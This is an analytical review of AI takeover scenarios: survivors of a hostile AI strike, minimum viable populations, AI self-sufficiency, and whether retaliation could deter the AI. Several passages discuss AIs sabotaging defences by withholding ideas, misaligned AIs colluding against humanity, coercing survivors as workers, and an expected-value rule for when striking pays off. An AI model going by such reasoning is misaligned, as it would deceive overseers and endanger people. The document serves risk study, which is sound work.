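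In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts the AI 2027 scenario's dates for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then.

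Buterin roughly estimates that better air would cut transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, within his range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

For measles, his claim holds only near the top of the range. One person with measles infects an estimated 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut in transmission would not stop it spreading. The figures also assume that nearly everybody has the equipment and uses it. They concern existing diseases, and an attacker could look for one against which the defences work badly. Buterin expects widespread genetic sequencing to give warning of new diseases.

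He does not expect people to win easily. A war with such weapons would still be extremely dangerous, and his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that drones could win suddenly and cleanly. He claims only that any attack would probably fail in part. He thinks a high probability of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking.

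His defences depend on three conditions:

- local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them;
- the leading AI must not be able to hack every country's or city's defences at once;
- it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

Buterin thinks the first could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He is more hopeful about hacking than most security experts, because developers with AI tools could find the flaws in their own code before releasing it. He wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and serve their interests, to protect them against persuasion. If time is short, he would settle for giving these assistants to politicians, officials and the programmers whose decisions matter most.

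The prospect of a partly failed strike deters an attacker only if it stands to lose something by failing. An AI that could safely hunt down survivors afterwards might lose only time by missing one person in a thousand, or about eight million people. To deter it, the survivors or a rival AI would have to be able to do it real harm. An AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes might also respond to better defences by waiting longer before it strikes.

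### Replies from Kokotajlo and Demski

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong with comments and conceded part of its argument. He suspected that events would be messier than AI 2027's race ending, which he and his co-writers had kept short and simple, and he could imagine a chaotic war instead of a single quick strike. Because he led the project, this concession weakens the scenario as evidence that a sudden strike would kill nearly everyone. A messy war would probably leave more people alive at first and require a much longer hunt for survivors.

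He still thought humanity would lose. By then a company and the US government would already trust a deceptive AI, which would be more skilled than its human opponents and in a stronger position. Careful preparation might stop a knockout blow, he thought, but humans would then have to win the war that followed. Even if France protected its power grid and networks from hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories.

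Kokotajlo also doubted that a trustworthy second-strongest AI would exist to install the defences. He expected the leading companies to buy, absorb or crush their competitors during 2028. Even if a rival with well-behaved AIs remained, he thought a six-month lag would probably be too long, because the stronger AI could sabotage the defences or find a strategy the defenders had missed. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one had a trustworthy AI.

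Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with him in the comments on the post. He thought a superintelligence's actual method would probably be better than any specific plan people could think up, so rebutting the scenario's plan proves little. He also argued that the defensive technology in the scenario would itself come from AIs, and the best AIs are all allies. If one device stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version. Demski did not think more companies would necessarily help, since they would train their AIs by similar methods on similar data.

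### Would defenders have enough time?

Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI might advance, disputed the importance of the six-month gap. He argued that if a takeover and building the physical infrastructure for defence both take years, a defender who starts six months late is still in a reasonable position. Whether he is right depends largely on how fast industry grows. The table shows the size of a defender's industry as a share of the leader's, if both start from the same size and double at the same speed.

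| Time for industry to double | Defender 3 months behind | Defender 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 84% |
| 1 year | 84% | 71% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The one-year doubling time in *AI 2027* supports Davidson, at least for the first few years. *AI 2027* also suggests that doubling might eventually take only weeks, and a six-month delay would then be hopeless. The table leaves out Kokotajlo's other worry, that a cleverer opponent may win with the smaller industry. But it shows why Davidson sees danger in merging all advanced AI work into one project, which would leave no second industry to defend.

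Davidson also thought sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI left out a good idea that the experts had found, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo answered that companies already neglect many sensible reforms without anyone concluding that they are malicious, and that an AI's omissions would look just as innocent. Davidson accepted that the company in the story would probably not go to that much effort.

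Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, raised a similar doubt in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced delusions before those delusions appeared. He also said that COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences against the next disaster. These examples are good reason to doubt that people would use Davidson's extra years well, though they don't show that the extra time would be too short.

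Even if several companies each had a powerful AI, survivors might have no protector if all the AIs were misaligned. Lukas Finnveden expected such AIs to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicts. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead. One defector could expose the rest, and people could reward it through laws and courts that they already had reason to uphold.

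Finnveden thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if that would prevent a takeover. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people could neither check nor enforce such a deal with a superintelligence. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that people might well not. But he replied that only a few people would have to make an offer, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small one. A defector's warning would be most useful before the first attack, while people could still reach shelter.

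## How many survivors it takes to persist and rebuild

As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe that killed virtually everybody would end humanity if it left the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People who escaped both a first strike and any search that followed would still have to be numerous enough to last.

### What makes a population viable

The size of a minimum viable population depends on the chosen chance of survival and time period. A 95% chance of lasting a century requires far fewer people than a 99% chance of lasting forty generations, so an estimate means little unless it states both. Estimates also differ in which dangers they include.

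Inbreeding is the best-known danger. In a small closed group everyone soon becomes related, and more children inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. A population loses 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic variety in each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size. This is the size of an ideal population, with equal numbers of men and women and similar chances of having children, that would lose variety at the same rate. In human groups it is often around a third of the head count. A group with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its variety per generation and nearly 10% over ten generations, which is more than the roughly 6% that the child of first cousins loses.

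Growth nearly stops this loss. If the same group doubled every generation, it would lose only about 2% in total, however long it lasted.

Chance variation in births and deaths can wipe out a very small group within a few generations, for example if most of the babies are boys. Suppose each woman has on average 1.1 daughters who grow up to be mothers, with the number varying at random. A group that starts with ten women has about a 14% chance of eventually dying out, and a group that starts with fifty has about a one in 16,000 chance. If the average is one such daughter or fewer, a group of any starting size eventually dies out.

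A local disaster, such as a drought, an epidemic or a failed harvest, can kill most of a group at once, even if its genes and birth rate are healthy. Having many people, or several groups too far apart for one disaster to hit them all, protects against this.

### From 98 people to 44,000

The lowest estimates are based mostly on genetics. Euronews (2018) compares two estimates of the crew needed for a multi-generation voyage between stars. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people would be enough. He says the same number could repopulate the Earth after a catastrophe. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith had put the minimum at 14,000, with estimates up to 44,000. Smith replied to Marin's result that a "genetic minimum viable population doesn't deal with real-world concerns".

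Marin assumed a crew that could follow strict rules about who had children with whom, and when. Smith used the demography of real populations, in which many people never have children, and allowed for a major disaster on the way.

The Tech Interactive's *What is the minimum number of individuals it would take to maintain* (2005) gives an older figure of about 160 founders, half men and half women, and adds that genetic engineering might halve it. Ecologists who study wild animals arrive at much larger numbers because they usually allow for bad years. Lochran Traill and colleagues (2007) found a median of about 4,200 individuals in published estimates for 212 species.

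| Estimate | People | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Marin | 98 | a closed ship with strict control of births |
| The Tech Interactive | about 160 | genetic variety |
| Traill and colleagues | about 4,200 | long-term survival of a typical animal species |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | a realistic society that meets a disaster |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. A few hundred people can probably avoid serious inbreeding if their numbers soon grow. A single population needs several thousand people to withstand a bad century.

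### The people who settled Polynesia and the Americas

Hanson based his threshold of 100 survivors on past colonisations. He wrote that groups of about seventy people seemed to have colonised both Polynesia and the New World, citing genetic studies from 1998 and 2005.

Neither study quite supports that. The 1998 study used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, so its estimate of about 70 founders counts only women, and it covers only New Zealand. A 2005 study raised the estimate to about 190 women, which suggests a founding group of several hundred people. For the Americas, Jody Hey's figure of fewer than 80 was an effective size, so the number of people must have been larger. Nelson Fagundes and colleagues (2018) put the effective size at about 250, which might mean 750 people or more, and some other genetic estimates are in the thousands.

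Even the corrected numbers show that a few hundred people can found a population of millions. But unlike random survivors, the Polynesian settlers arrived with crops, animals and the skill to sail back for more, and the first Americans were expert hunters.

Genetic studies also include only groups that survived. Archaeologists have found that Polynesians lived for centuries on small Henderson Island in the Pacific and then vanished, perhaps because trade with their neighbours had stopped. Corey Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) avoided this bias by simulating the first settlement of Australia and New Guinea, including the attempts that failed. They found that at least 1,300 people had to arrive to keep the risk of dying out at about one in ten.

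### Luisa Rodriguez's three collapses

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered three cases in which some people survive a modern catastrophe. She asked how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation, assuming no second catastrophe.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
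|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | none | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | fairly unlikely |

In one sentence she calls extinction "fairly likely" in the last case, but the rest of her analysis makes clear that this is a slip.

Her argument begins with a "grace period", in which survivors live on what the dead left behind. In theory, even the scarcest supplies would last 800,000 people for fifty years. Spoilage would shorten that, but she expects the supplies to last well over a decade, long enough for survivors to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

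The weak point is whether survivors could learn to feed themselves. Rodriguez herself describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The men of Burke and Wills's expedition in Australia, for instance, ate a desert plant called nardoo without knowing how to prepare it, and it gradually depleted their vitamin B1. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she thinks at least a tenth of them could go on feeding themselves without modern systems.

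Rodriguez then asks how high each group's risk of dying out would have to be for everyone to die. If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same odds, it would be 45%. She considers 99% far too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90%, her own upper limit, the chance that all 80 die out falls to about one in 5,000.

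All of this assumes that the groups fail independently. Rodriguez defends that assumption for scattered survivors who can hardly travel, but admits that a cold climate or a shared loss of trust could affect every group at once.

She expects later droughts, storms and diseases to cut the 800,000 to tens of thousands. Hanson's speculative model of extreme disasters gives a similar loss. In it, only one in fifty of the people who survive the disaster itself also survives the social collapse that follows, which would leave 16,000 of the 800,000.

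Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, an estimate that does not allow for damage to the climate or infrastructure. She names two main doubts. One is that shocks after a collapse might be more frequent or more severe than she assumed, which would matter most if all the survivors lived in one region. The other is that groups might deliberately avoid each other, perhaps for fear of disease, and stay too small, though she thinks the benefits of company would bring them together within a generation.

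Commenters on the post disagreed with her in both directions. One thought even her first case was too pessimistic, arguing that half as many people would have twice as much food each and that the Black Death did not reduce food production per head. Another feared that cooperation might fail in groups larger than about 100 and that hungry people might hunt the most useful animals to extinction.

Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, according to 80,000 Hours, the charity where she later worked. But she recorded spending only about an hour each on natural shocks and on whether small groups would find each other. Her estimate of the turning point is therefore rough, though it is the best available.

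### Worked example: 800,000 people or 5,000

If a strike left 800,000 people alive, spread as people are now, about one person in 10,000 would have survived. Greater London would have roughly 900 survivors, India about 145,000, Iceland about 40, and a typical town of 10,000 just one. Many would be alone at first, but in crowded regions others would be within a few days' walk.

If 5,000 survivors were split into forty groups of 125 and spread evenly over all the land outside Antarctica, each group would have an area the size of India to itself. Its nearest neighbours would be some 1,800 kilometres away, often across an ocean.

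| Threat | 800,000, spread as now | 5,000 in forty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inbreeding | minor once neighbours meet | serious if groups stay small and apart |
| Chance swings in births and deaths | negligible overall | about a 1 in 330 risk for a growing group |
| Local disaster | kills some groups | could end any one group |
| Danger common to all | the main threat | also a threat, with far fewer people to absorb it |

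The figure of one in 330 is for a group of 125 with about thirty women who can still have children, each having an average of 1.1 daughters, as in the earlier example. The more likely danger is that births do not exceed deaths. If the group stays at 125, its effective size is about 40, and it loses about 12% of its genetic variety in ten generations. A few marriages with another group in each generation would prevent most of that loss, but the distance of 1,800 kilometres would make them difficult.

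Distance between groups helps against local disasters. If there were forty groups, as with Jebari's refuges, and each independently had a 90% chance of dying out, all forty would die out only about 1.5% of the time. If each had a 99% chance, all forty would die out about 67% of the time.

No local disaster could kill nearly all of the 800,000. Their survival would depend on conditions they all shared, such as the climate, a lasting disease or widespread ignorance of how to grow food.

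At 5,000, the total falls below Rodriguez's range, so by her estimate extinction is more likely than not. That seems too pessimistic if the groups already live off the land. The Matis of Brazil recovered from fewer than 100 people, though not in complete isolation. Her estimate may be too optimistic for forty submarine crews, who would have few women, no farming experience and no familiar place to land.

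### Getting industry back

Surviving does not guarantee a return to modern technology. Hanson, who would fill his refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, thinks a tiny society would mostly have to repeat its ancestors' development, hunting and gathering until there were enough people to farm, then farming until the population was large and dense enough for industry. He expects humanity to regain its present numbers and productivity within about 20,000 years.

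If the population doubled every thousand years, as it did among early farmers, growing from 100 people to 8.2 billion would take about 26 doublings, or 26,000 years. With plenty of empty land and a growth rate of 2% a year, the same increase would take less than a thousand years. Lost knowledge would therefore hold a new society back more than low numbers would.

Rodriguez addressed the question in a draft that she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She is fairly confident that people would take up farming again, because after the last ice age it arose independently in several regions within about 5,000 years. The economist John Gowdy also links farming to climate. In *Our hunter-gatherer future* (2019), he points out that humans lived as hunter-gatherers for most of their some 300,000 years, until the unusually warm and stable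 period that began about 12,000 years ago.

Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. Rodriguez gives this as her main reason for becoming more pessimistic since she wrote the draft.

Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that any society with enough people and trade would have industrialized eventually, and that the Roman Empire or China's Song dynasty nearly did. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks industrialization was much more contingent. In his account, sustained growth needed people who understood why techniques worked as well as how to use them. It also needed a culture, which emerged in Europe, where scholars in rival states could freely exchange and criticize each other's ideas. Earlier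 bursts of invention, he argues, lacked that combination and faded.

Mokyr's view is partly encouraging for survivors, who could inherit explanations that took centuries to discover, such as germ theory. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in very dry countries that a nuclear war would probably spare. But survivors could not get a culture of open argument from books so easily.

Small groups also lose skills. With few teachers and learners, each generation is unlikely to produce somebody better than the last, and difficult crafts decay. Rodriguez cites the Torres Islanders of Vanuatu, who forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and could no longer leave. Forty groups of 125 would be much more likely to lose skills this way than a few towns of several thousand.

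She thinks a shortage of fuel would slow a recovery but not prevent it. In 2018 one open-cast mine in the United States produced twice as much coal as all of Britain had in 1850, and survivors could also make charcoal from wood.

Rodriguez starts from the 10,000 or so years between farming and industry, with 90,000 years as a pessimistic alternative. She guesses that leftover tools, books and institutions would make the return to industry between 3 and 90 times faster. It would then take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic case. Most of the speed-up comes from a five- to tenfold gain from surviving institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that gain, the range of 100 to 3,700 years becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000.

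She estimates the odds of recovery at 97% or more by comparing these periods with the natural extinction rate of the genus *Homo*, which is less than one in 870,000 a year. *Extinction of the human species* reports Seth Baum's warning that this rate ignores how older threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. The rate is even less suited to a few thousand survivors, because an ordinary drought might kill them.

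Recent work on where recovery would be easiest mostly favours places with spare farmland, local energy and few neighbours. Nick King and Aled Jones (2021) looked for countries that could preserve a complex society while others declined, and chose New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland. Their list overlaps with the rankings of island refuges, but all these studies assume that most of each place's people are still alive. After a strike that killed 99.99% of people everywhere, New Zealand would still have excellent land and hydroelectric dams, but only about 520 people to run them.

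### If the attacker is still there

Hanson and Rodriguez both assume that the worst is over once the catastrophe ends. If a hostile AI kept operating, they would have much less reason for optimism. One commenter thought Rodriguez was too gloomy about ordinary collapse, but made an exception for a future war in which billions of drones hunted down survivors, even in bunkers.

The grace period depends on survivors being able to use cities, warehouses and ports, but they might have to stay away from all of them. Rodriguez expects people to find each other at water sources and along roads, by lighting fires on high ground or by using radios, but the same behaviour could give them away to the attacker. She expects avoidance to end within a generation, but it would then make sense for as long as the attacker remained. Small groups would stay small, and inbreeding and the loss of skills would continue.

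Rodriguez's calculations with independent groups no longer apply if an attacker can search everywhere, because all the groups then face the same danger. Population growth would not make up for the losses. A search with a 2% chance of finding each group every month would remove about 21% of the groups a year, while few populations without modern medicine have grown by more than 2 or 3% a year.

The outlook would be better if the AI ignored remote people until they started to rebuild civilisation, as *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* suggests it might. A few thousand farmers or hunters could then persist much as Rodriguez describes, if the AI's industry left them enough land and water. But even if they survived the natural dangers, they might never regain industry, because starting to rebuild would bring another attack.

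## Whether scattered survivors could threaten an AI in control

An AI that had taken over the world would have little reason to attack people who started to rebuild unless they could harm it. Survivors could do so by retaliating with weapons that outlasted the strike, disrupting the power and machines that the AI runs on, or building a rival AI. The prospect of any of these might also deter the AI from striking in the first place.

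The strike would take away much of what survivors needed for this.

| Way | Without communications | Without industry | Without command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliating | crews may not know who attacked | missiles already aboard still work at first | most crews have no lawful order to fire |
| Disrupting | groups cannot coordinate, or tell what is still running | simple tools may be enough if nothing guards the equipment | small groups can act alone |
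| Building a rival | experts cannot find each other | no new chips and no steady power | nobody to organise the work |
| Deterring the strike | the AI has to know of the threat beforehand | the threat needs weapons that already exist | the AI has to expect crews to fire without orders |

Survivors seem least likely to threaten the AI by building a rival AI. Rodriguez guesses that they would need at least a century to rebuild industry, and an AI with working factories would keep improving during that time. Some survivors could run a small existing model on salvaged computers and solar panels for a few years. It might help them purify water or mend a pump, but they couldn't train a rival with that equipment. The danger would be greater after a much less thorough strike that left tens of millions of people and some chip factories in the same region.

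### Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory, in its reply to RAND, argued that survivors hardly matter because taking control requires very few deaths. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the country's nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered.

The record supports the main point, although more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died in five days of fighting. Counting them roughly triples the share of the population killed, but the total is still well under one person in 2,000. But the surrender worked because the Netherlands still had a chain of command. The Dutch commander, Henri Winkelman, could order his army to stop, and nearly all of it did. Germany then ran the country largely through Dutch officials, police and railway staff. After a strike that killed almost everyone, nobody could surrender on behalf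 of people in submarines and forests, and those survivors would have no reason to expect mercy if they gave up.

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, at any speed it chose. The German occupation of the Netherlands is evidence that control makes killing easier. Once the occupiers had subdued the country, they used its thorough population register to deport and murder about 102,000 of its roughly 140,000 Jews.

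Resistance by essential workers did not end the German occupation of the Netherlands. In September 1944 about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and blocked food shipments for several weeks, and about 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. Allied armies ended the occupation the following May. Survivors of a worldwide attack would have no ally outside the disaster area.

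### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued from three early 16th-century conquests that a small force can take over a much larger society. He was answering people who think an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports that gave Portugal a commanding position in Indian Ocean trade.

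Kokotajlo thinks that weapons gave conquerors such as Cortés only a modest advantage. He suggests that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had experience from earlier conquests, while their opponents had never met anything like them. Most of Cortés's soldiers were local allies, about 98% by Kokotajlo's estimate. An AI with no army of its own might likewise win by advising some people in a fight against others.

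Critics replied that smallpox explains much of Cortés's and Pizarro's success. Kokotajlo at first added the condition that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him. But Afonso took harbours and left most of the interior to its rulers, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed. The three cases are good evidence that an AI could gain control without overwhelming force, but weaker evidence that it could control scattered people, because Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires that had a capital and a ruler to capture.

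People without a capital held out much longer. In 1598 the Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, and over the next few years they destroyed every Spanish town south of the Biobío river or forced its people to leave. They kept most of that land until the Chilean army conquered it in the 1880s. In Guatemala, the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. The Mapuche, however, were a large farming people who learned to fight on horseback and traded with the Spanish. They kept Spain out of their land but never endangered Spanish rule in Peru.

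Smaller groups have held out for decades without threatening those in power. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974 because he did not believe the Second World War was over. He and his companions killed up to 30 islanders, but the Philippine government carried on as before. In Lithuania, tens of thousands of partisans fought Soviet rule after 1944, but about 20,000 died and organised resistance had almost ended by 1953.

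Dispersed fighters have won wars, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan in 2021. But the Taliban had havens across the border in Pakistan, a population that could feed and hide them, and an opponent that could withdraw. Survivors of a worldwide strike would have no such havens or population, and an AI that had taken over the whole planet would have nowhere to withdraw to. This evidence suggests that being scattered helps people survive but gives them little power over whoever is in control.

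### What still needs people

The stronger case that deaths would hurt the AI is that it would lose its human maintainers, even if the survivors did nothing. The RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon imagined an AI spreading a disease with drones. The Sociable quotes their judgement that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

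Electricity would probably fail first. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and engineers needed until early the next morning to restore Spain's transmission network. If no engineers had been alive, it would have stayed down. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only enough fuel to run them for a few days.

A general collapse would not stop every machine. Hydroelectric plants can run for some time unattended, solar panels last 25 years or more, and hardly anyone would be left to compete for the power. An AI that had prepared a few sites with their own power supply could continue there on a small scale, but it would then need to replace its hardware. If chips failed at random with an average life of six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range, half would be left after about four years and a tenth after 14. So the AI could strike without a working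 chip industry if it were confident that it could build one within several years.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of when this dependence ends. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would have to repair and replace its power stations, buildings and chips, mine the quartz for new chips, and cope with solar storms and the pollution from its own factories. Cotra wrote that AIs clearly could not do this yet, but that they might within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

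Cotra's test covers what AIs are doing as well as what they know. If people still built and repaired power stations, an AI that knew how to do this work would have to rush to deploy robots after killing them. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate quickly once the technology works, with regulation and habit delaying them by a couple of years at most. She also expects a period in which a few people still work in parts of the supply chain and nobody knows whether the AIs could manage without them.

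*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots, which manufacturers make in the thousands or tens of thousands, are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor software, which could improve fast. Lee thinks the hardware is also inadequate. The robots' hands lack the touch sensors and fine control of human hands, and the robots run for an hour or two on a battery and need frequent repair, while a human body can work for decades. In many factories, a simpler machine already does 90% of a task, and a person sets the box of parts beside it.

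Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate from production doubling every year. Starting from 10,000 robots in the first year, total output would pass a million in the seventh year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. That would be fast enough for her forecast if a few million robots would do, but too slow if the AI needed Lee's 100 million to a billion. These figures assume that no robot wears out. If each one lasted only a week, keeping one million working would take 52 million new robots a year.

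Chip factories also depend on people, though less visibly. More than 80,000 people work for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Lee expects machines already do most of the routine work in such factories. People are still needed because machines break, and thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee says that if every worker in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

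Cotra answers that chips are so scarce that companies would profit from training AIs on those tasks, and that more capable AIs would learn the rest by trial and error. Her first point is more convincing for chip factories than for the mines and small companies that supply them, where the incentive to automate is weaker. She expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, so her forecast depends on the technology that she and Lee disagree about most.

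*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) counts millions of other robots already in use, including autonomous cars, drones and household machines, and warns that a hostile AI might take control of many of them through a software update. Most of these machines drive, fly or clean, and few could repair a transformer. The paper adds that if robots did take over repair work, trained people might be in short supply after an attack. That would also make it harder for survivors to restore services for themselves.

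On present evidence, an AI that killed nearly everyone in 2026 would lose most of what it runs on within weeks. Lee's objections about durability and remote work sites suggest that Cotra's figure of ten years is too short. However, an AI would need only part of the present economy, since it would not have to feed, house or clothe anyone.

### Survivors as workers

An AI without enough robots might want to keep some people alive. Cotra notes that AIs could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. In the debate with Lee, she asked whether a thousand unskilled people could keep a population of AIs running if they wore cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct their work. She later suggested thousands of people working alongside millions of robots.

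Lee agreed that such an arrangement would be possible long before full automation, but thought it would take tens of millions of people. Work such as replacing cables on poles or clearing a fault in a Chilean mine is spread around the world, and someone has to be there to do it. He hoped people would refuse to live that way.

If Lee is right, an attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people, far too few to maintain the AI even if they all obeyed. Cotra's view implies that a few thousand might be enough, and that the AI would choose them before it attacked. Random survivors would have little to bargain with, because most would be in the wrong place with the wrong skills. The chosen workers would have more power than any other survivors, since they could stop work together or damage the equipment they maintained. But the AI could threaten them in return, and the Dutch railway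 strike shows that an occupier with spare workers can withstand a labor strike.

### Before and after self-sufficiency

Survivors could do the most damage during the ambiguous period that Cotra expects, when an AI would have some robots, a few working power sources and a shrinking stock of chips, and losing one important site might ruin it. An AI that struck well before it could look after itself would fail whether or not anyone attacked it. If it struck well afterwards, its industry would not depend on the survivors and could replace whatever they destroyed.

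Survivors would have only a short time to use that weakness. They would have to work out that an AI was responsible, find out what it still depended on, and reach it without help. Most isolated groups could do none of this. A polar crew could not leave its station, and uncontacted peoples would not know that the AI existed. People who survived near an important site would have the best chance, but the AI would also have the most reason to look for them.

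Ajeya Cotra has also described a stage well past self-sufficiency. AIs would then be so much better than people in any physical contest that human helpers would be a hindrance, and every country would rely on a fully automated military. Survivors with hand tools and a few old weapons would pose no danger to an AI at that stage.

### What one submarine could hit

Missile submarine crews are the main exception among these weak survivors, because the crew of an average American boat would have about 90 warheads. But the states that built these boats planned to use them against each other, and a crew that fired at a foreign country would probably kill other survivors and leave the AI running.

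To threaten the AI, a submarine crew would have to know that an AI was behind the attack. In an October 2025 exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A crew that had lost contact would have to do this without the intelligence agencies that such a committee could consult.

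Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered how an intact United States, acting alone and at short notice, could counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He assessed detonating nuclear weapons in space, which could damage electronics and power networks with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and building specialised AIs to hunt the rogue one. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable. He left out direct strikes on power or computing sites because, after a brief look, he thought they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

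An electromagnetic pulse with worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of nuclear warheads, several times as many as an average submarine carries. Ordinary walls weaken the pulse, and Vermeer thinks large computing centres may be especially well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable, but an AI might restore itself from backups or keep working through shielded robots. He adds that nobody could know the real effect without trying it.

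Two of his objections would matter less to survivors. He worried about destroying the power and communications that people would need to fight back, and about provoking other nuclear states. After a worldwide strike, few working networks would be left to lose and few governments to provoke. Other submarines might still be at sea, though, and their crews could mistake the explosions for an enemy attack.

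Survivors trying to destroy every copy of the AI would face the same problem as an attacker trying to kill every person, because each extra independent site would make a miss more likely. In principle they could do more harm by hitting something the AI could not replace, such as its only means of making new chips. Its existing chips would still work for years, though, and in that time it might build a substitute. The attack would also destroy factories that later generations might need. A single boat could therefore do serious damage to an AI that depended on a few sites, but very little to one with a large, spread-out industry.

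### Whether the risk would put an AI off

Deterrence has to work before the strike, so it depends on what the AI expects survivors to do. Vermeer left out of his paper any methods of deterring an AI, although he thought they were likely to be a critical part of any overall strategy. Nuclear deterrence theory assumes an opponent that values its own survival and knows what it stands to lose.

The risk of retaliation an AI might accept depends on how well it expects to do without striking. Suppose complete success is worth 1, destruction is worth 0, and not striking has an expected value of *w*. If survivors have a probability *q* of destroying the AI after a strike, striking is better only when 1 − *q* is greater than *w*. An AI that expects a 20% chance of being shut down if it waits has a *w* of 0.8, so it would accept up to a 20% risk of fatal retaliation. An AI that is almost certain it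 is safe, with a *w* of 0.995, would accept at most a 0.5% risk.

The probability *q* could easily be small. As an invented example, suppose ten submarines are on patrol and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently. At least one escapes about 65% of the time. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance its crew fires, a 20% chance it aims at the right target, and a 10% chance the damage is fatal to the AI. The overall risk is then about 0.65%, or one in 150, at which the frightened AI would strike but the comfortable one would not. The risk is low even though a submarine is likely to survive, because several further things have to go right for its crew.

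So an uncertain chance of retaliation deters an AI mainly when it already has little to fear from people. Threatening to shut it down sooner would lower *w* and make a strike more attractive. An AI that was only slightly deterred could also wait for better ways to find submarines and more robots to replace its human maintainers, both of which would lower *q*.

An AI without long-term goals might not respond to the threat, because it might not care whether it survived. An AI confident that copies of itself would survive somewhere might give little weight to losing most of its hardware. By contrast, an AI that could satisfy most of its aims without killing anyone would have a high *w*, and even a slight risk of retaliation or breakdown would weigh against a strike.

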